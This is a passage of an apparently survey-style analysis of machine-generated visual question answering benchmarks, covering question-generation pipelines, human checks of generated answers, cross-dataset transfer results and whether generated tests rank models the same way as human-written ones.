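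An earlier project, *Leveraging Video Descriptions to Learn Video Question Answering* (2016), used generated questions for training but not for its final test. It generated more than 170,000 question-answer pairs from video descriptions. Online workers cleaned a subset and corrected about 10% of the pairs in a second step. People wrote the 2,461 pairs in the final test, but they worked from the videos' titles and descriptions, so their questions may be limited in much the same way as generated ones.

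### Models that write questions from the picture

A vision-language model can take the image itself as input, so it doesn't need a caption written by a person, though some systems still generate one along the way. In *AutoVQA-G* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a model describes the image, then uses the image and description to write a question and answer. It also marks the part of the image that the answer refers to. A larger model checks the result against the image and scores it. If the score is below 0.9, another model revises the instructions and the system tries again, up to five times. In one example, the checker rejected a question about a "balloon leash", and the next attempt, about a phone, passed.

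This check can catch errors that VQ²A's filter can't, but the checking model may misread the picture too. Hu and colleagues had people re-annotate only the marked regions, and scored the questions and answers automatically. On VizWiz photographs, the original human annotations scored 0.762 on one automatic metric and GPT-4o's scored 0.907. GPT-4o's answers may be better, but the metric may also be biased towards the way models phrase things.

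Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to correct the captions before generating questions for *MHPR*, a benchmark about pictures of people. Three models describe each picture. A language model then splits the descriptions into attributes such as clothing and age, looks for contradictions, and generally accepts the version that most of the models gave. This removes errors that only one model makes. But if two of the three misjudge someone's age in the same way, the language model will probably accept the mistake.

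In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model writes questions from the image alone, rewrites them to be harder, and discards rewrites that seem unanswerable or no harder than the originals. It then trains on the rest. After two rounds, the average score of its questions rose by about 82%. The score combines variety with GPT-5.4's ratings of how much searching and reasoning a question requires, but it doesn't measure whether the model can answer its own questions correctly.

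### What people find when they check

Writing a sensible question seems easier for these models than answering it correctly. For *Teaching What to Look For* (2026), two people checked 344 generated questions about videos, along with their generated answers. All but one of the questions were about something in the video, but only 310 of the answers (90.1%) were correct. The researchers used only the questions for training.

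*InsightVQA* (2026), a benchmark about emotions in pictures, reports a similar figure. Three people checked 7,200 generated items and judged 92.64% of the answers correct. Each item had only one rater, so the check doesn't show how often the raters would have agreed. For *AutoViVQA* (2026), a Vietnamese dataset, three people reviewed 1,000 items. The main remaining problems were questions with several possible readings, answers that were too general, slightly unnatural phrasing and, rarely, details that weren't in the image.

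Reviewers had much more to fix in *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (2025), where they changed about 40% of the initial 11,742 question-answer pairs written by Gemini. The changes ranged from small rewordings to complete rewrites, so that 40% isn't the share of wrong answers. One unsuitable question asked what the narrator was wearing.

To reduce manual checking, *CaptionQA* (2025) uses models to select the questions that people review. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer every multiple-choice question, with extra options for marking it as ambiguous or unanswerable. If both choose the answer in the key, the question enters the benchmark directly. Otherwise, a person reviews it. This reduces the number of questions people review by more than 90%, but an error in the key gets no human review if both models choose the same wrong answer.

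### Four new questions for each of 540 images

In June 2026, Singla, Garg and colleagues published *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, which compares questions that the same model wrote when given different amounts of text. They took 540 images and their original questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions, with answers, for each image: three using both text and the image, and one, the Vision-Grounded version, using the image alone.

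The researchers tested eleven models on all the questions and used another language model to judge the answers. In their main results, every model scored lowest on the Vision-Grounded questions, where scores ranged from 10.0% to 42.0%. Scores on the original questions ranged from 39.8% to 74.3%. Six of the models also answered without the images.

The scores in this table are averages for five of those six, all of them fairly small open models:

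| Version | Text given to Gemini | With image | Without image | Answers people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | not applicable | 46.5% | 6.0% | none reported |
| Question-Guided | the original question | 19.6% | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| Subquestion-Guided | simpler questions about the image | 28.5% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Multi-Signal | the original question, simpler questions and a summary | 34.7% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
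| Vision-Grounded | none | 13.4% | 2.8% | 42.8% |

The table leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, the sixth model, because its published figures conflict, as do those of the five models tested only with images. Singla and colleagues also publish scores for six categories of image. The average of these scores, weighted by the number of images in each category, matches the overall scores of the five small models but not those of the other six. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weighted average on the Vision-Grounded questions is 51.9%, while the main results say 35.9%. The two figures differ by 16.0 points for four of the six models and by 6.0 points for the other two.

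By the category scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse on the Question-Guided version (46.3%) than on the Vision-Grounded one (49.3%). Also oddly, for the five affected models with category scores for all four versions, the best of the four scores matches the published score on the original questions to a tenth of a point. A mix-up seems likely, and until someone resolves it, these results can't show how much harder the new questions were for the stronger models.

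The paper's text also reports that open models scored 10% to 16% on the Vision-Grounded questions, but its table lists the open model Qwen3.5-9B at 42.0%, the highest score of all.

### Whether the lost points came from clues in the text

Singla and colleagues argue that differences in score between the versions must reflect how far each wording lets a model answer from memorised text patterns, because the images stay the same. Their own test makes this unlikely. Without the images, the six models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions, so removing clues from the text could lower their scores by only a few points.

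The five small models' score with images fell by 33 points between the original and Vision-Grounded questions, while their score without images fell by about 3. Even if every correct answer to an original question without its image came from a clue in the wording, removing those clues would explain only 6 of the 33 points. The scores without images could be somewhat too low, because a model that replies that it can't see an image gets no credit for an answer it could have guessed. But the models would have had to miss a great many correct guesses this way to explain the rest of the drop.

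The small models scored about 9 points lower on the Question-Guided version than on the Subquestion-Guided version, which doesn't fit the explanation well either. Gemini received the original question only for the Question-Guided version, so that version should have been easier if text from the original made a question easier to guess.

A simpler explanation is that Gemini followed its instructions and wrote harder questions. All four prompts specified questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as comparing things or calculating from what the image shows. An original question or a list of simpler ones gave Gemini something answerable to build on, while with only the image it also had to choose the subject.

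Another difference is that only the Vision-Grounded prompt had a guideline against describing or hinting at visual elements in the question. In the prompts Gemini received for the other three versions, an instruction about how to use the supplied text replaced that guideline. This could matter because a question that avoids naming its subject can be difficult even for a model that sees the image perfectly well, since the model has to work out what the question refers to.

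Two or three people reviewed each of Gemini's answers and corrected 42.8% of those in the Vision-Grounded version. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are difficult. They report that reviewers agreed on whether an answer was correct in about 98% of comparisons. But all the reviewers saw Gemini's answer before giving their own, which may have led them to accept some of the same mistakes.

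To show that the new questions are answerable, the researchers gave the models a related question and its answer as a worked example. On each version tested, the matching kind of example raised scores by 8.0 to 18.5 points on average. The examples were about the same image, so they may have helped simply by revealing part of what it shows. The researchers didn't run this test on the Vision-Grounded questions, which had no source question to use as an example, so it doesn't show whether those can be answered.

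The corrections matter most to anyone building a benchmark this way. Gemini had the images as input when it wrote the Vision-Grounded questions, unlike COCO-QA's rules and VQ²A, but it still answered more than two in five of them incorrectly. VQ²A's questions are much easier, but their answers come from captions by people who had seen the photographs, and about seven in eight were valid.

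## Whether skill on one benchmark carries over to the other

If COCO-QA and the VQA dataset measure the same ability, a model that learns to answer questions from one should also do fairly well on the other. Researchers can check this with a cross-dataset test, training a model on one benchmark and testing it on the other without further training. The score also depends on how similar the benchmarks' questions and accepted answers are, so a low score can have several causes.

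Changpinyo and colleagues trained the same model separately on four sets of questions and tested each version on all four. The sets were COCO-QA, VQA v2, and two generated by their VQ²A method, one from COCO's captions and one from the web descriptions in Conceptual Captions.

| Trained on | COCO-QA | VQA v2 | VQ²A (COCO) | VQ²A (web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA | 70.3% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
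| VQA v2 | 35.9% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 41.6% |
| VQ²A (COCO) | 55.9% | 60.0% | 72.6% | 56.8% |
| VQ²A (web) | 42.1% | 56.5% | 65.6% | 76.4% |

Scores are easier to compare within a column than across columns, because the tests differ in size and scoring. COCO-QA accepts one answer per question, while the other three tests use the consensus rule with ten answers. But in the generated sets, the ten answers are often copies. If VQ²A produced only one answer to a question, the answer key lists it ten times, and the consensus rule then requires an exact match.

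The VQA v2 test has about 65,000 questions, but each generated test has only 500, all checked by hand. Sampling error alone could shift a score on 500 questions by about four points either way. On the full, unchecked generated sets, every score was 1 to 8 points lower, but the order of the four models was the same.

The size of the COCO-QA test is uncertain. Changpinyo and colleagues list 108,700 training questions and 38,600 test questions, but the whole dataset has only 117,684. They also list 4,700 test images, which would mean about eight questions per image, compared with fewer than two in training. The test probably has about 9,000 questions, the number left after subtracting the training questions from the total. If it had 38,600, most of them would also be training questions, and the 70.3% would be inflated.

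### Why training on COCO-QA leads to 11.7%

The model trained on COCO-QA scores 11.7% on VQA v2, while giving the most common answer to each type of question, without the photographs, scores about 32%. The model does worse because "yes" and "no", the answers to more than a third of the VQA v2 questions, are never correct in its training data, so it learns not to give them.

Changpinyo and colleagues also trained models on parts of the VQ²A questions from COCO, each with only one type of answer:

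| Answers in the training questions | All VQA v2 questions | VQA v2 questions with that type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38.4% | 94.3% |
| Nouns | 10.5% | 32.5% |
| Colours | 6.7% | 55.6% |
| Numbers | 3.9% | 25.4% |
| All types | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The four partial scores add up to 59.5%, almost the same as the 60.0% scored by the model trained on all answer types. Each type therefore contributes its own share of the score, and a model trained without a type loses that share. Only 32% of VQA v2's answers are nouns, so the model trained only on noun answers scored 10.5%, about as low as the model trained on COCO-QA. The noun-trained model's questions came from the same generator and captions as those used to train the full model.

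By these figures, yes/no questions account for about 38 points of the 48-point gap between the models trained on COCO-QA and VQ²A. That may be an overestimate, because the yes/no scores are surprisingly high. The model trained on VQA v2 got 96.3% on yes/no questions and 68.8% overall, while LXMERT, a stronger model in a table by Banerjee and colleagues, got 88.2% on yes/no questions and 72.5% overall.

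Banerjee and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion without relying on those figures. Their model trained on WeaQA, which also generates its questions from COCO's captions, scored 46.8% on VQA v2, with 72.1% on yes/no questions. Yes/no questions contributed about 27 of the 46.8 points. Without those points, the model would have scored around 19%, much closer to COCO-QA's 11.7%.

Training only on WeaQA's template questions, which are much like COCO-QA's with yes/no questions added, gave a score of 32.5%. The models also differ, so the questions alone may not explain the difference in scores, but the result is consistent with missing answer types causing much of COCO-QA's failure.

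They can't explain all of it, however. COCO-QA has questions about objects, colours and numbers, and the three VQ²A models trained on those types scored 21.1% between them, almost twice COCO-QA's 11.7%. The amount of training data is probably not the main reason either. The model still scored 55.4% when trained on a tenth of the VQ²A questions, about 350,000, though COCO-QA has less than a third of that number.

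COCO-QA's wording may be part of the reason. *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels* (Zhang, Maidment and colleagues, 2021) measured the differences between nine datasets with a distance that is zero when two collections have the same distribution. COCO-QA's questions were 0.44 from VQA v2's in grammatical features, such as length and number of prepositions, and 0.15 in meaning. The human-written questions in Visual Genome were much closer, at 0.16 and 0.07. The photographs in COCO-QA and VQA v2 hardly differed, with distances of 0.00 and 0.03 on two measures.

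The captions also limit how well skill carries over, which is easier to see with VQ²A because its questions cover all the main answer types. On "what color" questions in VQA v2, the model trained on VQ²A's COCO questions scored 64.8%, close to the 69.2% of the model trained on VQA v2. The gap was wider on "how many" questions (29.4% to 49.3%) and "what time" questions (11.9% to 23.6%). Captions seldom mention the time, and Changpinyo and colleagues point out that a count can have more than one valid answer, such as "several" instead of a number.

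### Separating the causes

To find out how much of the failure comes from the captions, researchers could train one model on COCO-QA and another on human-written questions with the same answers in the same proportions. They could then test both on VQA v2 questions that have those answers and ask about the same kinds of things. If the COCO-QA model still did much worse, answers missing from its training data couldn't be the reason.

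The closest published experiment seems to be Chao, Hu and Sha's *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering* (2018). They removed the yes/no questions from VQA v2 and turned each dataset into a multiple-choice test. Each question had the correct answer and six wrong ones, which a program chose in the same way for every dataset. The model scores each option separately, so it can choose an answer that never occurred in its training data. One of the datasets, Visual7W, contains questions that people wrote about COCO photographs, mostly beginning with words such as "what", "where", "when" and "why".

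| Trained on | Training questions | VQA v2 without yes/no | COCO-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA | 78,736 | 33.3% | 75.8% |
| Visual7W | 69,817 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Visual Genome | 727,751 | 50.1% | 65.5% |
| VQA v2 without yes/no | 276,875 | 53.8% | 60.3% |

The model trained on COCO-QA beat random choice, which would get about one question in seven right, but scored 20.5 points below the model trained on VQA v2. Yes/no questions can't explain this gap. The number of training questions can't explain it either, since Visual7W has fewer than COCO-QA but led to a score 10.6 points higher. A model trained on a sixteenth of the VQA v2 questions, about 17,300, scored 43.6%.

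This result still doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because Visual7W has "why" and "when" questions and COCO-QA has neither. Giving a model a list of options doesn't make up for a lack of training on those questions. The result does show that adding "yes" and "no" answers to COCO-QA wouldn't have been enough to make it a good substitute for human-written training questions.

Models trained on human-written questions did better in the other direction, scoring between 58.0% and 65.5% on COCO-QA. But a model trained on only a sixteenth of COCO-QA, about 4,900 questions, scored 65.2%. The model apparently needed only a few thousand examples to learn much of what is peculiar to COCO-QA's questions and answers.

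Chao and colleagues also tried to reduce the mismatch without retraining the answering model. Using a sixteenth of the new benchmark's training questions and their answer options, they adjusted the numerical representations of its questions and answers to resemble those of the benchmark the model had trained on. With this adjustment, a model trained on COCO-QA scored 37.5% on VQA v2, up from 33.3%. Benchmark pairs that included COCO-QA gained about 4.5 points on average, more than any other pair, so differences in phrasing probably caused some of the original loss.

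### Transfer between human-written benchmarks

Questions written by people don't guarantee good transfer either. Chao and colleagues compared Visual7W with the original VQA dataset using a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a model guesses which of the two an item comes from. The model was right 52.3% of the time from the photograph alone, hardly better than chance, but 76.3% from the question alone, 74.7% from the correct answer alone, and 95.8% from the wrong options alone.

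Yes/no questions are an obvious clue to which dataset a question comes from, since Visual7W has almost none. After Chao and colleagues removed them from the VQA dataset, a model could still identify the source from the question 69.7% of the time. More recent benchmarks are even easier to tell apart. In *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki and Ozawa, 2025), a model identified which of 11 benchmarks an example came from 90.0% of the time using the question and 99.3% using the image, question and answer together. Many of the 11 cover specialized subjects, such as documents or mathematics, which makes them easier to identify.

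With yes/no questions removed, Chao and colleagues' model scored 65.7% on Visual7W when trained on Visual7W and 53.4% when trained on the VQA dataset. On the VQA dataset, it scored 55.6% when trained on that dataset and 28.1% when trained on Visual7W.

Much of this loss came from the wrong options rather than the questions. Visual7W has three wrong options per question, all written by people, while the VQA dataset has 17, most of them random or common answers. When a program chose the wrong options for both datasets in the same way, the loss fell from 12.3 to 5.9 points on Visual7W and from 27.5 to 8.1 on the VQA dataset. These remaining losses are far smaller than the 20.5 points lost between COCO-QA and VQA v2 with the same kind of options, so skill carried over imperfectly between the datasets with human-written questions, but better than it did with COCO-QA.

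Four years later, stronger models had the same problem. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) took two models already trained on millions of captioned images, then trained and tested them on VQA v2, Visual Genome, GQA (whose questions come from templates) and VizWiz (whose questions come from blind people asking about their own photographs). Both models did worse on any benchmark they hadn't been trained on, by at least 5.3 points in the main results.

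Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also controlled for missing answers, although they didn't include COCO-QA. A model limited to Visual Genome's most common answers could score at most 52.7% on VQA v2, largely because Visual Genome has no yes/no questions. When the researchers counted only test questions whose answers were available to the model, scores usually rose, but a clear gap remained.

Some of the remaining gap came from how the questions were worded. VQA v2's training questions with the answer "chair" mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while GQA's ask "What kind of furniture is ...?" A model trained on VQA v2 got 48% of the "chair" questions right on VQA v2 and 38% on GQA. Strict marking also contributed to the gap, since scores rose by as much as 33.5 points when people judged the answers, and generally rose more on benchmarks the models hadn't trained on. Even then, models did better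 on the benchmark they had trained on.

### Whether generated questions are less biased

Changpinyo and colleagues conclude from their results that VQ²A's questions are more varied than VQA v2's, cover more answers and are less biased. A model trained on VQ²A's COCO questions scored only 8.8 points lower on VQA v2 than a model trained on VQA v2. When both were tested on VQ²A's COCO questions, the VQA v2 model scored 28.2 points lower. A model trained on VQ²A's questions about web images also beat the VQA v2 model on COCO-QA, 42.1% to 35.9%, although it had trained on different photographs from COCO-QA's.

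But three of the four tests consist of questions made from captions, and VQ²A generated two of those tests. These tests favour a model that has learned how caption-derived questions and answers are phrased. On VQA v2, the only human-written test, training on human-written questions worked best.

Differences in answer length could also exaggerate the losses. VQ²A's answers from COCO average 1.85 words and VQA v2's average 1.1, so a model trained on VQA v2 might reply "table" when VQ²A's answer is "on the table". Banerjee and colleagues found the opposite problem with their WeaQA model. For 42% of the questions, the model's reply contained the expected answer but was longer, such as "red car" instead of "car". They checked 100 of these replies and judged 87% plausible.

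The claim about bias is also hard to reconcile with a baseline that Changpinyo and colleagues trained on VQ²A's COCO questions without the photographs. It scored 48.9% on VQA v2, so the photographs added only 11.1 points. They acknowledge that this shows a language bias. Knowledge of which answers are likely is evidently part of what carries over from generated to human-written questions.

Even so, VQ²A was a large improvement on earlier caption-derived training data. The next table adds two benchmarks, GQA and OK-VQA, whose human-written questions require outside knowledge:

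| Training data | VQA v2 | GQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA | 11.7% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| WeaQA | 46.8% | 33.7% | not reported |
| VQ²A (COCO) | 60.0% | 51.3% | 18.0% |
| VQ²A (web, then COCO) | 61.1% | 52.1% | 19.7% |
| The benchmark's own training questions | 68.8% | 61.8% | 22.1% |
| VQ²A (COCO), then the benchmark's own | 71.6% | 63.3% | 36.0% |

The generated questions helped most where human-written ones were scarce. Training first on VQ²A raised the score by 13.9 points on OK-VQA, which has only 8,300 training questions, and by 2.8 points on VQA v2, which has 582,000. These gains show that the generated questions are useful for training, but not that a test made from them would measure the same thing as VQA v2.

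### Whether both kinds of benchmark rank models alike

Developers often use a benchmark to choose between models, and for that a generated test only has to rank them correctly. Changpinyo and colleagues suggest using VQ²A's questions this way because their four models ranked in the same order on the manually checked and unchecked questions. This supports skipping the manual check, but both sets are generated, and the order is different on VQA v2. The model trained on VQA v2 ranks first there and third on both generated sets.

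Each of those models had trained on a single dataset, which gave it an advantage on that dataset's test. A better study would compare how current models rank on caption-derived and human-written questions about the same photographs, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of images and from text.

*SynthDocBench* (2026), a generated benchmark on long documents with charts and other images, compares six models' scores on it with their published scores on MMLongBench-Doc, which uses real documents. The rank correlation was 0.657, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few models, about 9% of random orders would match at least that well, so this is weak evidence that the two benchmarks rank models alike.

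Established benchmarks also rank models differently, so perfect agreement would be too much to expect. Suzuki and Ozawa ranked 27 models on 26 benchmarks and compared each ranking with the average of all 26. Rankings from broad benchmarks such as MMStar and MMBench matched the average relatively well, while those from ChartQA and DocVQA, which cover charts and documents, matched it less closely.

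The subject of the pictures can change how models rank, even when the questions are generated in the same way. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025) tests models on generated benchmarks in seven areas. Among the five best models overall, Qwen2 72B came second on pictures of animals, with 75.0%, and last on pictures of people, with 61.7%. A generated benchmark could therefore rank models differently from a human-written one simply because its pictures are different, so it would be very useful to compare the two kinds on the same photographs.

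Who writes the questions can also matter. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) tested four models on questions about images that people or AI models had altered to break the norms of cooperative conversation. On questions with two possible answers, all four were less accurate when an AI model had made the changes. On open-ended questions, the AI-written changes hurt LLaVA much more than the other three, so the choice of writer could affect how large the gaps between models appear.

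Researchers have done more of these comparisons with text-only benchmarks, and the results are mixed. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) compare 12 language models' scores on generated questions with their scores on MMLU-Pro, an established test of knowledge and reasoning, and report a correlation of 0.967. The correlation is between scores, not ranks, so models with similar scores could still rank in a different order on the two tests.

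*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares systems that look up documents before answering. When the systems used different language models, generated and human-written questions didn't rank them consistently. On three of the four datasets, the generated questions were generally more specific and technical than people's, which were often general or vague.

Generated questions can also be valid but too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions often met the original guidelines and cost far less, but language models found them easier than the human-written ones. If the best models all score close to 100% on an easier version, that version can still distinguish them from weak models but can't show which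 of them is best.
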